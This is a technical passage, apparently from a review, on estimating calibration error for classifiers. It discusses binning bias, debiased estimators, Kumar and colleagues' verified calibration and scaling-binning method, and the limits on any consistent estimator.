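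The average estimate on the simulated data differed from the estimate on the real data by up to 3.4 percentage points (19.7 against 23.1 percent for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100), which is more than many of the biases being measured. The fitted calibration curves are also smooth and have only one or two parameters, so they can't swing back and forth inside a bin. The simulations therefore measure sampling bias well but could not have revealed a large discretisation gap.

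### Opposite errors and the choice of B

The average estimate combines the sampling bias with the discretisation gap:

$$E\bigl[\widehat{\text{ECE}}\bigr] = \text{true ECE} + \text{sampling bias} - \text{discretisation gap}$$

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) derives the same identity for the case where an evaluator learns only whether a score passes a threshold. The identity has an extra term in this case because the evaluator doesn't know the scores and must use the midpoint of each bin instead.

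Sampling bias raises the estimate and binning lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. For example, a model might have scores near 0.5 and a true frequency that alternates many times within each bin between 0.04 above the score and 0.04 below it. Its true ECE is 0.04, but its binned calibration error is 0. With ten equal-mass bins and 1,000 cases, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.04, which is correct only because the sampling bias happens to equal the discretisation gap. A perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would also get about 0.04. With 100,000 cases, both models get about 0.004, which is closer to the true ECE for the calibrated model but further from it for the miscalibrated one.

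More bins reduce the discretisation gap but raise the sampling bias, so an intermediate number of bins gives the least total bias. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this number grew with the size of the test set. For calibrated models it was four or fewer, which makes sense because such models have no discretisation gap to reduce.

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* gives a rate for the best choice. It assumes that η is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that η changes by at most L times the change in the score. With equal-width bins, the discretisation gap is then at most (1 + L)/B, and the total error is on average at most

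$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

As B grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to n^(1/3), and it then shrinks like n^(−1/3). Making the guaranteed error ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many cases.

Futami and Fujisawa used n^(1/3) bins, rounded down, in their paper's experiments. This gives 21 bins for 10,000 cases, and the customary 15 bins for about 3,400 cases. But the best multiple of n^(1/3) depends on L, which nobody knows for a real model. If L is 1, the bound is smallest at about 49 bins for 10,000 cases, and even then it guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.12 of the true ECE on average. That is too loose to support a reported calibration error of a few percent.

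The bound covers the worst case that the Lipschitz assumption allows, and the gap will be smaller for many models. If η crosses the diagonal only once, for example, only the bin containing the crossing contributes to the gap. That bin holds roughly 1/B of the cases, and their errors are at most (1 + L)/B, so the gap shrinks like 1/B² instead of 1/B and fewer bins are enough.

### The correction from meteorology

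A different approach is to estimate the sampling bias and subtract it. Meteorologists worked this out for the reliability term of the Brier score, which is the squared calibration error. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) showed that the usual calculation overestimates this term, and proposed a less biased estimator. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2011) pointed out that the usual calculation makes forecasters too optimistic about the score they could reach by recalibrating, since part of the miscalibration they hope to remove is only noise.

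In the notation used here, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B} n_b\left[\,(\bar{y}_b - s_b)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n_b-1}\,\bar{y}_b\,(1-\bar{y}_b)\,\right]$$

The term to remove in each bin is the variance of the observed frequency, y_b(1 − y_b)/n_b, but y_b is unknown. Substituting ȳ_b for it gives a value that is slightly too small on average, because

$$E[\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)] = y_b(1-y_b)\,\frac{n_b-1}{n_b}$$

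Dividing by n_b − 1 instead of n_b compensates exactly. The subtracted term then has the same average as the noise it is meant to remove, whatever y_b is. (The appendix by Kumar and colleagues calls it an estimate of a standard deviation, but it is a variance.)

Suppose a bin holds 100 cases with a score of 0.8, and the event happens in 74 of them. The squared gap is 0.06² = 0.0036. The correction subtracts the amount that chance alone would add on average, estimated as 0.74 × 0.26/99, or about 0.0019. This is more than half of the squared gap, and subtracting it leaves about 0.0017.

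In a second bin of the same kind, the event happens in 78 cases. The squared gap is now 0.0004 and the correction is about 0.0017, so the result is −0.0013. A squared error can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it sometimes has to be. If the bin is perfectly calibrated, the estimates must average zero, so negative ones have to balance the positive ones. For a calibrated bin of this size and score, the result is negative about two times in three, and the positive results are rarer but larger. Replacing negative results with zero would bring back some of the upward bias, and more of it if done in every bin rather than once for the total.

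Ferro and Fricker also prove that no completely unbiased decomposition exists. Bins with a single case prevent an unbiased estimate of the reliability term. The expected value of any quantity computed from n_b outcomes is a polynomial in y_b of degree at most n_b. The squared gap (s_b − y_b)² has degree two, so a bin needs at least two cases for an unbiased estimate. Siegert's (2013) version of the formula, in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, leaves the value for a single-case bin uncorrected.

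Siegert also tested the correction on simulated forecasts with six possible values, using 100 test sets of 250 forecasts each. The true squared error was 0.0338. The usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012, which is within the range of chance for 100 repetitions. The average squared distance from the true value fell by only about 5 percent, because most of the error in a single estimate was random scatter, which the correction does not reduce.

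The correction matters more when the forecasts are good. Siegert applied it to ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. With ten bins, it lowered the estimate of squared calibration error from 0.00091 to 0.00041. The estimate's standard deviation was about 0.00045, so after the correction the forecasts were no longer distinguishable from calibrated ones.

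Roelofs and colleagues tested the correction on their simulated classifiers, using 15 bins. On perfectly calibrated models, the corrected estimate with equal-mass bins had the least bias of any method except a kernel-based one, which did badly on the realistic models. Their own estimator, which adds bins for as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from bin to bin, had a lower mean absolute bias on the realistic models than the corrected estimate did (0.347 against 0.504).

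The correction does not reduce the discretisation gap, because it removes only the excess of the plug-in estimate over the binned calibration error. For the model above whose frequency alternates by 0.04, the plug-in estimate at 1,000 cases was right by accident, and debiasing would bring it down to about zero. People also tend to use more bins with debiased estimates, since extra bins no longer inflate the estimate on average. That does reduce the gap, but the correction provides no way to determine how many bins are enough.

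### How many cases does debiasing save?

Earlier work in meteorology had shown that the plug-in estimate is biased. Kumar and colleagues then proved that the corrected estimate needs far fewer cases when there are many bins. Their two theorems concern a model with squared calibration error 𝓔² and B distinct scores, each occurring with probability at least 1/(2B). Equal-mass bins meet this minimum with high probability if they are chosen using enough data, but equal-width bins may not. The goal is for the estimate to fall between 0.5𝓔² and 1.5𝓔² with probability at least 1 − δ.

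- Theorem 5.3: the plug-in estimate achieves this if n is at least c (B/𝓔²) log(B/δ).
- Theorem 5.4: the debiased estimate achieves it if n is at least c (√B/𝓔²) log(B/δ).

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The theorems don't give its value, so they show how the required number of cases grows but not the number itself. Increasing the number of bins from 1 to 100 multiplies the required number of cases by 100 in the first theorem and by 10 in the second, ignoring the logarithm.

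In the plug-in estimate, noise in each bin adds a positive error of order 1/n, so the errors from B bins add up to order B/n. After the correction, each bin's error is zero on average. Because these errors are independent, they largely cancel, and their sum is only about √B/n.

The effect is large for models that are nearly calibrated. With 100 bins, frequencies near 0.5 and a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.02, 𝓔² is 0.0004. The plug-in bias is 25/n, which stays above half of 𝓔² until n reaches 125,000. Debiasing leaves noise from the same source, with a standard deviation of about 3.5/n, which falls to half of 𝓔² at roughly 18,000 cases.

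The proof also requires every bin to receive roughly its expected share of cases, which takes somewhat more than B cases in total, so it doesn't show that ten cases are enough to evaluate a hundred bins. The condition in Theorem 5.4 ensures this when the calibration error is small, but it may not when 𝓔² is larger than about 1/√B, and the theorem as stated is then too strong. The advantage of debiasing also fades on very large test sets. With B and the model fixed, the middle term of the decomposition eventually dominates, and debiasing doesn't change that term, so the errors of both estimates shrink like 1/√n.

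Kumar and colleagues tested the two estimates on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. They used 3,000 of the 10,000 validation images to recalibrate a VGG-16 network and reduce its outputs to 10 or 100 distinct scores per category. They treated the other 7,000 images as the population and drew samples of various sizes from them with replacement. They computed both estimates on each sample and compared them with the squared calibration error on all 7,000 images, repeating this 1,000 times.

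The debiased estimates were much closer to the target, especially with small samples or 100 bins. With 10 bins the results were less clear, although debiasing avoided the worst estimates. This was a fair test of sampling bias because the samples came from the 7,000 images, so the target was known exactly. The discretisation gap did not affect the test because the network had already been reduced to a finite set of scores.

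A further experiment used the estimates to choose a model, with 6,000 images for recalibration and 4,000 for evaluation. With fewer bins, a model has fewer distinct scores and its predictions are coarser, so it is better to use as many bins as the calibration target allows. For a calibration error below 1.5 percent, the debiased estimate allowed 100 bins per category, while the plug-in estimate allowed only 15. The model with 15 bins had a 13 percent higher mean squared prediction error, so the sampling bias ruled out a better model that met the target.

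### Why the absolute error is harder to correct

No unbiased correction exists for the usual ECE, because it takes absolute values. The expected value of any estimate computed from the n_b outcomes in a bin is a polynomial in y_b. But |s_b − y_b| is not a polynomial, since it has a corner where the frequency equals the score, which is where a calibrated model sits.

Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a heuristic that estimates the bias and subtracts it from the original estimate. In each bin, they draw simulated frequencies from a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency ȳ_b, with variance ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/n_b. They compute the ECE from these simulated frequencies and average it over many draws. The bias estimate is this average minus the original estimate.

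"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" tested the correction on ImageNet by recalibrating the top score of a VGG-16 network with Platt scaling and treating 47,000 images as the population. With 15 or 100 equal-mass bins and 1,000 resamples, the corrected estimates were much closer to the binned ECE of the whole set than the plug-in estimates were. CIFAR-10 gave similar results. The paper offers no guarantee for the correction and leaves a better method to future work.

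The heuristic corrects too little for well-calibrated models, where the bias is largest. The simulation starts from the observed gap, which chance has already moved away from zero, so the simulated noise flips the gap's sign less often than the original noise did. Under the normal approximation, the method removes on average √2 − 1, or about 41 percent, of the bias for a perfectly calibrated model. The estimate of 0.040 for ten bins and 1,000 cases would fall to about 0.023, although the true value is 0.

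### A confidence interval for the squared error

Debiasing corrects the average of the estimate, but a single estimate may still be far off. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives a range that contains the squared calibration error with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, once the test set is large enough.

Sun and colleagues begin with another form of the debiased estimate. For each case, let u be the outcome minus the score. The plug-in estimate for a bin squares the average of the u's, which means multiplying every u by every other u and by itself. The products of different cases have the right average because their noise is independent. The bias comes from multiplying each u by itself, since a square is never negative. Sun and colleagues leave out these squares and average only over pairs of different cases. The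 result is identical to the formula above when all scores in a bin are equal, and it also correctly handles scores that vary within a bin.

This estimate is approximately normal with a spread of order 1/√n when the model is miscalibrated, but its spread is only of order √B/n, the rate in Theorem 5.4, when the model is calibrated. A confidence interval built for one case is wrong for the other, and nobody knows in advance which case applies. Sun and colleagues therefore build the interval for the miscalibrated case, adjust it to exclude negative values, and include zero whenever the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model.

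For top scores, bins of width 1/50, 10,000 cases and a 90 percent interval, their formula gives a value of about 0.00023 for this threshold. Its square root is about 1.5 percent, so any debiased root-mean-square estimate below that is compatible with perfect calibration.

Comparing a binned statistic with what a calibrated model would produce predates ECE. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test for logistic regression sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It compares the total with a chi-square distribution with B − 2 degrees of freedom, whose mean is B − 2 rather than zero.

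Many researchers put error bars on calibration estimates with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set with replacement. In simulations with 100 cases per test set, Sun and colleagues found that when the calibration error was small, nominal 90 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less than 90 percent of the time. Resampling treats the test set as the population, so a gap that arose by chance is treated as real in every new sample, and debiasing each sample does not remove it. The intervals that Sun and colleagues proposed had close to 90 percent coverage. Two other general methods also reached 90 percent, but with wider intervals.

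On CIFAR-100, they compared networks recalibrated by temperature scaling with networks trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with confidence. For a DenseNet, the estimated root-mean-square calibration error was 5.2 percent (interval 4.3 to 6.0) with temperature scaling and 7.7 percent (6.8 to 8.4) with focal loss, a clear difference. For a ResNet, the estimates were 5.8 percent (4.9 to 6.6) and 6.2 percent (5.3 to 7.0). The ResNet intervals mostly overlap, so a table with only the two estimates would suggest a ranking that the data don't support.

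For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated calibration error was 4.5 percent. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3 percent, which suggests miscalibration. Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.3 percent, which is compatible with both perfect calibration and a serious error, so the test set was too small to decide. They write that their method "suggests the opposite", which is too strong a conclusion from this interval.

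The interval covers the true squared error only if η and the bins meet certain conditions. If η is Lipschitz, the number of bins for top scores must grow faster than n^(1/4) but more slowly than n, so that the discretisation gap becomes negligible compared with the noise. If the bins stay fixed, the interval covers only the binned error. Sun and colleagues recommend a number of bins proportional to n^(2/5) to minimise the average squared error of the estimate. With a constant of 1, this gives about 40 bins for 10,000 cases, compared with 21 under the n^(1/3) rule, which was derived for the plug-in estimate of the absolute error.

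## What did Kumar and coauthors find, and what did "verified" mean?

Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling and found that its measured calibration error at least doubled when they used more bins. They concluded that Platt and temperature scaling leave models less calibrated than earlier papers had reported. But sampling bias also grows with the number of bins and could explain part of the increase, perhaps most of it. They proposed restricting a model to finitely many scores so that anyone with enough labelled data can measure its calibration error. "Verified" refers to this measurement, so a verified error may be small or large.

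### The error rose with the number of bins

The main experiment used VGG16, a 16-layer network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories and gets 64.3 percent of them right. Kumar and colleagues divided the 50,000 validation images into three parts. They fitted Platt scaling to the top scores of 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to choose equal-mass bins, and computed the binned root-mean-square error on the remaining 25,000. They did this for different numbers of bins.

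With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error was about 0.02. It rose as the bins became finer, and Kumar and colleagues write that the real error is "at least twice as high". The binned error never exceeds the true error, so the highest binned value is the best lower bound. They report that the rise was statistically significant, based on 90 percent bootstrap intervals. The absolute error on ImageNet also rose, with both equal-mass and equal-width bins.

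For CIFAR-10, Kumar and coauthors used a VGG16 network with 93.1 percent accuracy. They split the 10,000 test images into 1,000 for Platt scaling, 1,000 for choosing bins and 8,000 for measurement. The root-mean-square error again rose with the number of bins. The absolute-error results were inconclusive because the intervals were too wide. They attribute this to the smaller dataset and to the network's high accuracy, which leaves a much smaller calibration error to detect.

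All of these experiments used Platt scaling. The case against temperature scaling rests on the theory, which applies to any method with continuous scores.

### Could sampling bias explain the rise?

Raising the root-mean-square error from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.0012 to the squared error. With B = 100 bins and n = 25,000 cases, sampling bias alone can add as much as B/(4n) = 0.001. So if the plotted values were ordinary plug-in estimates, they would be weak evidence that finer bins had revealed hidden miscalibration.

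An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper raised this problem. The reviewer took the plotted values to be plug-in estimates and asked whether debiased ones would depend less on the number of bins. The version NeurIPS published doesn't include that comparison.

Kumar's *Uncertainty Calibration Library* (2019) partly resolves this, because its script for the experiment corrects the values before plotting them. The script computes the plug-in estimate on the test set and on 1,000 bootstrap resamples, then plots twice the original estimate minus the median of the resampled ones. As in their heuristic for the absolute error, resampling adds noise a second time, and the resulting increase over the original estimate serves as an estimate of the bias. When a user asked about this formula in the library's GitHub thread *Bootstrap uncertainty details* (e-pet, 2022), Kumar replied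 that the "bootstrap will do a debiasing".

It does so only partly, because the script applies the correction after taking the square root. Let 𝓔² be the squared binned error and β the sampling bias of its plug-in estimate. The plug-in root-mean-square estimate is then about √(𝓔² + β), and the resampled estimates are about √(𝓔² + 2β), so the plotted value is about

$$2\sqrt{\mathcal{E}^2+\beta}\;-\;\sqrt{\mathcal{E}^2+2\beta}$$

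If β is much smaller than 𝓔², this is very close to 𝓔. If β is larger, much of the bias remains. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives about 0.59√β instead of 0.

Suppose the binned error were exactly 0.020 for every number of bins. The table shows what the script would then plot for 25,000 test images, using the largest bias compatible with an accuracy of 64.3 percent. At that accuracy, the average of y_b(1 − y_b) over equal-mass bins can't exceed 0.643 × 0.357, or about 0.23.

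| Bins | Plug-in estimate | Value after the script's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| 128 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 256 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| 512 | 0.071 | 0.044 |

The commands in the repository run the ImageNet experiment with powers of two from 2 to 512 bins. Even after the correction, a model's estimated error could therefore double over that range while its actual binned error stayed the same. The real bias is probably smaller, because accuracy differs a lot between low-scoring and high-scoring bins. If y_b(1 − y_b) averaged 0.15, the corrected value at 512 bins would be 0.037.

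Sampling bias explains little of the published rise if the curve passed 0.04 at 64 bins, but could explain nearly all of it if that took 512. The paper's text doesn't give the number of bins at that point. The bootstrap intervals don't show how much of the rise is due to bias, because they measure random scatter around each value, while the leftover bias raises the values systematically.

It is also uncertain whether this script produced the published plot, because Kumar directs readers to a separate archive for the exact code used in the paper, and the repository version may differ. If the published values were uncorrected, the table's middle column applies, and sampling bias could double the error at 128 bins.

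The CIFAR-10 rise is even weaker evidence because, with 8,000 test images and 93.1 percent accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model's estimated calibration error could rise from about 0.007 with 16 bins to about 0.019 with 128, after the script's correction.

A real increase from 0.02 to 0.04 would require a fairly irregular calibration function. Within the 15 original bins, the signed error would need a standard deviation of about 0.035, meaning that among images with similar scores, the classifier's accuracy would vary several percentage points above and below the fitted curve. This is possible, but if the calibration function is smooth, the binned error should level off after a few dozen bins.

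The debiased squared estimate could resolve this because it leaves no bias of this kind, and Kumar has made the network's ImageNet outputs available for download. The result would show how large the underestimate was for this network, but it would not affect the proof that binning underestimates calibration error.

### What "verified" means

Kumar and colleagues start with the task of checking, before a model is deployed, that its calibration error is below a chosen threshold. They argue that a large enough test set can establish this for a model that outputs finitely many distinct scores, but that no test set can for a model with continuous scores unless we make assumptions that nobody can check.

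Theorems 5.3 and 5.4 guarantee that, with high probability and given enough test cases, the estimate of the squared error is within 50 percent of the true value. This means the estimate of the root-mean-square error is at most about 29 percent too low or 22 percent too high. Neither theorem assumes anything about how the event's frequency varies with the score.

"Verified" means that the model's calibration error has been measured, not that the model is well calibrated or that a computer has checked a proof about it. If the measured error is too high, the user can collect more data or try a different recalibration method. The measurement applies only to cases like those in the test set. Kumar and colleagues list calibration when conditions change and no new labels are available as an open problem.

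The library makes the same distinction. Its main function first checks whether scores repeat often enough to count as discrete. If so, it estimates the calibration error; otherwise, it sorts the scores into 15 equal-mass bins and returns what the documentation describes as a lower bound. One example program therefore prints "> " before the error of a continuous model but not before that of a binned one.

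In the repository version, the function for confidence intervals passes 0.1 as the error rate to another function that expects a percentage, so the default interval is nominally 99.9 percent instead of 90 percent. It is also based on only 100 resamples.

Another reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper proposed keeping the Platt-scaled model in use and treating the binned version only as a check, arguing that if the binned model's error is below the threshold, the Platt-scaled model's error must be too. This doesn't follow, because the binned model's error is the smaller of the two, so verification covers only the model that outputs the binned scores.

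Binning a model's outputs removes errors that binning only its evaluation would hide. Suppose half the cases in a bin get a score of 0.68 and the other half 0.72, but the event happens in 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. Both scores are wrong by 0.12. If the model instead gives every case 0.70, it is calibrated there, because the event happens in 70 percent of the cases with that score, though the model still can't tell the two groups apart.

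### The scaling-binning calibrator

Histogram binning produces finitely many scores, but it needs a lot of data because it estimates each score from the labels in a single bin. Platt scaling needs little data but produces continuous scores. Kumar and colleagues combined the two methods in their scaling-binning calibrator. Each of its three steps uses a separate part of the recalibration data.

1. Fit a curve g, such as Platt's S-shaped function, that maps the model's original scores to the observed outcomes with the least squared error.
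2. Apply g to the second part of the data and choose B bins that each hold the same number of fitted values.
3. Apply g to the third part and average the fitted values in each bin. From then on, every case whose fitted value falls in a bin gets that bin's average as its score.

Only the first step uses labels, so the other two could use unlabelled cases. Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes that each step uses a separate part of the data, but in their experiments they used the same data for all three steps because this worked better.

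The third step distinguishes the method from histogram binning, which would average the labels instead of the fitted values. Suppose 1,000 cases fill 100 bins, ten to a bin, and one bin covers fitted values from 0.70 to 0.75. The average of its ten labels can only be a multiple of 0.1, and its standard deviation is about 0.14. The average of its ten fitted values lies between 0.70 and 0.75. If those values are spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation of their average is about 0.005, roughly thirty times smaller.

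The difference matters more as the number of bins grows. With label averages, noise can add as much as B/(4n) to the expected squared calibration error, the same limit as for sampling bias. With averages of fitted values, a bin of width w_b adds at most about w_b²/(4n). The widths sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1, and all the bins together add at most about 1/(4n), however many there are. This limit holds even if a few equal-mass bins are wide because scores are sparse there.

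The drawback is that any error in the curve carries over to the averages. If g is 0.05 too high throughout a bin, the bin's score will also be 0.05 too high, no matter how many cases step 3 uses. Averaging the labels instead would correct such an error, given enough cases.

### Theorem 4.1

The theorem compares the finished model with the best curve in the chosen family, for example the best possible Platt curve. Write CE for the root-mean-square calibration error. If the number of recalibration cases n satisfies

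$$n \ge c\left(B\log B + \frac{\log B}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{CE(binned model)}^2 \;\le\; 2\min_{g}\,\text{CE}(g)^2 + \epsilon^2$$

The first term in the sample size ensures that every bin gets a roughly equal share of the cases. The second covers the cases needed to fit the curve and average its values. The family of curves must have finitely many parameters, and each curve must map different inputs to different outputs. The result also requires technical conditions on smoothness and on the fitted parameters converging to a unique best choice.

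The factor of 2 comes from combining the error of the curve with the noise from averaging. If the best Platt curve has an error of 0.05, the theorem's upper bound on the binned model's error is about 0.071, even with unlimited data. In practice the binned model may have a smaller error than the curve, because errors within a bin can cancel.

Histogram binning needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε². For 100 bins and ε = 0.02, B/ε² is 250,000, while the corresponding expression for scaling-binning, 1/ε² + B, is 2,600. These aren't actual sample sizes, since both expressions leave out constants and logarithms. Kumar and colleagues don't give a value for c, and they leave to future work how the guarantee depends on the number of parameters and on δ.

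The advantage also depends on choosing a suitable family of curves to fit. With unlimited data, histogram binning gives every bin its exact event frequency and has no calibration error, while scaling-binning retains the fitted curve's average error in each bin. Scaling-binning should therefore do better when labels are scarce or bins are numerous, but histogram binning should do better with enough labels.

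### Results against histogram binning

On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated the probability of each of the ten categories separately. They drew 1,000 images with replacement, applied both methods, and measured the error on all 10,000 images, repeating this 100 times. Because they treated the 10,000 images as the whole population, sampling bias did not affect the comparison. With 100 bins per category, scaling-binning had 35 percent lower error.

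On ImageNet, they recalibrated only the top score, again with 1,000 images, and measured the error on all 50,000. The two methods had about the same error with one or five bins. Scaling-binning had lower error with ten or more bins, and its error was nearly five times lower with 100 bins.

The plots behind both results show squared error, which the repository's script also computes. If the ratios come from those plots, the root-mean-square error was about 19 percent lower on CIFAR-10 and lower by a factor of about 2.2 on ImageNet.

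For the top score on CIFAR-10, histogram binning had lower error than scaling-binning when there were few bins, and scaling-binning was better only with more than about 30. Kumar and colleagues suggest this happened because the network was so accurate that there was little to recalibrate. They advise practitioners to try both methods when using few bins.

They also checked the theory on simulated data, where they knew the true frequencies. With 2,000 cases, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 20 multiplied histogram binning's squared error by 3.7, while scaling-binning's squared error stayed nearly the same. This simulation favoured their method, because the true calibration function belonged to the family they were fitting.

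In a second simulation, they moved the true frequency away from such a curve by 0.02, up or down at random for each score. With ten bins and 3,000 cases, the squared error of scaling-binning was about a fifth of that of the fitted curve alone. The curve is off by about 0.02 at every score, but the binned model averages over many scores, so the errors cancel.

### What the bins cost

Replacing all the scores in a bin with one average discards the differences between them, which can make predictions less accurate. Kumar and colleagues measure accuracy by mean squared error, which is the Brier score. Their Proposition D.4 shows that binning raises it by at most a constant times 1/B, provided there are enough cases per bin. (The statement of the proposition gives this condition the wrong way round, but the proof uses the right one.)

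With unlimited data, the proof limits the increase to at most 4/B, or 0.04 for 100 bins. This limit is very loose, given that Kumar and coauthors plot the CIFAR-10 results on an axis from 0.04 to 0.08. If the fitted curve is calibrated, the exact increase is the variance of its scores within the bins. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, this variance is 1/(12B²), or about 0.0008 with ten bins and less than 0.00001 with 100.

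The new method can be more accurate than histogram binning because it allows more bins for the same calibration error. On CIFAR-10, when the calibration error had to stay below 2 percent, its mean squared error was 9 percent lower than that of histogram binning. Kumar and colleagues don't report a similar comparison with unbinned Platt scaling on real images, so their image results don't show how much accuracy is lost by binning.

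Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, object to both uses of binning. If the bins serve only to evaluate a continuous model, the result depends on the choice of bins. If they are part of the model, performance is likely to suffer because training doesn't take them into account. For instance, a neural network can't be trained through binned outputs by ordinary backpropagation, because a small change in a score usually leaves the output the same.

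The objection to binned models is correct about training, but it doesn't show that the loss is large, and Ciosek and colleagues don't measure the loss when they make the argument. Platt and temperature scaling are also applied after training, so the network isn't trained to account for them either. With 100 bins, the calculation above suggests that the additional loss in mean squared error is tiny. Recalibrating only the top score changes neither the model's answers nor its accuracy. The objection is stronger for very coarse bins and for systems that have to train on their own recalibrated scores.

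Whether even a small loss is worth accepting depends on why someone wants calibrated scores. The reviewer who asked about the debiased estimates also pointed out that forecasters usually try to make the best predictions overall, which may favour scaling alone. Scaling-binning is more useful to someone who must show that the calibration error is below a limit, but the reviewer had not seen anyone else choose forecasts to meet such a limit in practice.

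Mean squared error is also a poor measure of ranking, which binning can harm more. With 100 equal-mass bins, the top one percent of cases all get the same score. A hospital that could follow up only the 50 riskiest of 50,000 patients would have about 500 tied for first place. It could avoid the tie by ranking patients with the original continuous score and using the binned score only as the stated probability.

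## Can any estimator of true calibration error be consistent?

An estimator can be consistent, but only in a weak sense. If the number of bins grows more slowly than the test set, the binned estimate converges to the true ECE for any given model and population. We can't know in advance how many cases this takes, because at every test set size the estimate is still badly wrong for some populations. Every other estimator has the same problem unless we make assumptions about the calibration function that data cannot confirm.

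### Letting the bins shrink

Theorem 1 of Vaicenavicius and colleagues assumes that η is Lipschitz, so its slope never exceeds some constant L, and that someone chooses the bins without looking at the data. The theorem concerns a sequence of ever finer sets of bins, in which the width of the widest bin shrinks to zero. With unlimited data, the plug-in estimate for each set converges to that set's binned calibration error. As the bins become finer, these limits converge to the true ECE:

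$$\lim_{B\to\infty}\;\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \text{true ECE}$$

In a bin of width w, the score varies by at most w and η by at most Lw, so the signed errors in the bin differ by at most (1 + L)w. If the bin contains errors of opposite sign, each has size at most (1 + L)w, so cancellation removes very little of the calibration error when bins are narrow.

The theorem assumes unlimited data for each set of bins before moving on to the next, so it can't be used to choose the number of bins for 10,000 cases. With finite data, the noise and the discretisation gap have to shrink together as n grows. The noise is at most √(B/n) on average, and the gap with equal-width bins is at most (1 + L)/B, as before. Both vanish if B grows without limit while B/n goes to zero. The n^(1/3) rule and √n bins both satisfy this condition.

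Since n/B is the average number of cases per bin, each bin must keep gaining cases as the test set grows. If every bin always held about 20 cases, the bins would become narrower but their averages would stay just as noisy. For a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, Chatterjee and Barber calculate that the squared estimate averages about B/(6n). With n/20 bins, that is 0.0083 at every sample size, which corresponds to a root-mean-square calibration error of about 9 percent when the true error is zero. With √n bins, the average falls from 0.0017 at 10,000 cases to 0.00017 at a million.

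They also simulated models whose calibration functions were a smooth curve, a line with ten narrow spikes, and a wave of increasing frequency. Estimates from ten fixed bins got worse as the function became wavier, and estimates from n/20 bins stayed too high. Estimates from √n and n^(1/3) bins eventually came close to the true value, but needed much larger samples for the wavier functions.

Convergence doesn't require the signed error r to have a bounded slope. For any δ > 0, some continuous function g lies within an average distance δ of r. Averaging within bins can't increase that distance, so replacing r with g changes the true and binned errors by at most δ each. With fine enough bins, the discretisation gap for g is negligible, so the gap for r is at most about 2δ, which can be made arbitrarily small. Chatterjee and Barber use a similar approximation to prove that their own estimator,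 which compares cases with neighbouring scores, converges to the squared calibration error for every fixed model and population. The Lipschitz condition is still useful because it gives a rate of convergence for the binned estimate.

### What no estimator can guarantee

Suppose a model's possible scores fill some interval around a value c, as a neural network's usually do. Let Ê_n be any estimate of the squared calibration error 𝓔² computed from n labelled cases. Chatterjee and Barber state, adapting an earlier theorem about confidence bounds, that for every n

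$$\sup_{P}\,\bigl|\,E[\hat E_n] - \mathcal{E}^2\,\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{c(1-c)}{2}$$

Because the supremum is over all populations P, for any estimator there is a population for which its average answer is wrong by c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount as close to that as we like. This is 0.125 for c = 0.5, 0.045 for c = 0.9 and 0.005 for c = 0.99. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it is the same for ten cases as for a billion.

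The proof uses two populations that can't be distinguished with a test set. In both, the scores are spread evenly over a tiny range around c.

- In the smooth population, the event happens with probability c in every case. The calibration function is constant and the model is almost perfectly calibrated.
- In the scrambled population, the range consists of M equal slivers. For each sliver, we toss a biased coin once. With probability c, the event always happens for scores in that sliver, and otherwise it never does. The calibration function jumps between 0 and 1, and the squared calibration error is about c(1 − c).

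We can tell the two populations apart only if two cases fall in the same sliver, where the scrambled population always gives them the same outcome. The chance of this is at most n(n − 1)/(2M), or about 1 in 2,000 with 1,000 cases and a billion slivers. If no two cases share a sliver, each outcome comes from its own coin toss, as in the smooth population. So the estimator's average answer, taken over the coin tosses as well as the samples, is almost the same for both populations. But the correct answer is 0 for the smooth population and c(1 − c) for the scrambled one, so any single answer is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2 for one of them. A larger test set doesn't help, because we can choose M after learning its size.

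For the true ECE, the two correct answers are 0 and 2c(1 − c), so any estimator's worst-case error is at least c(1 − c), or 0.25 for scores near 0.5. The true ECE for such scores lies between 0 and about 0.5, so always answering 0.25 without looking at the data does as well in the worst case as the best possible estimator.

Kumar and colleagues start from a choice of bins and give a counterexample where those bins fail. Estimators that don't use bins also fail on the scrambled population, because the problem is the limited number of cases.

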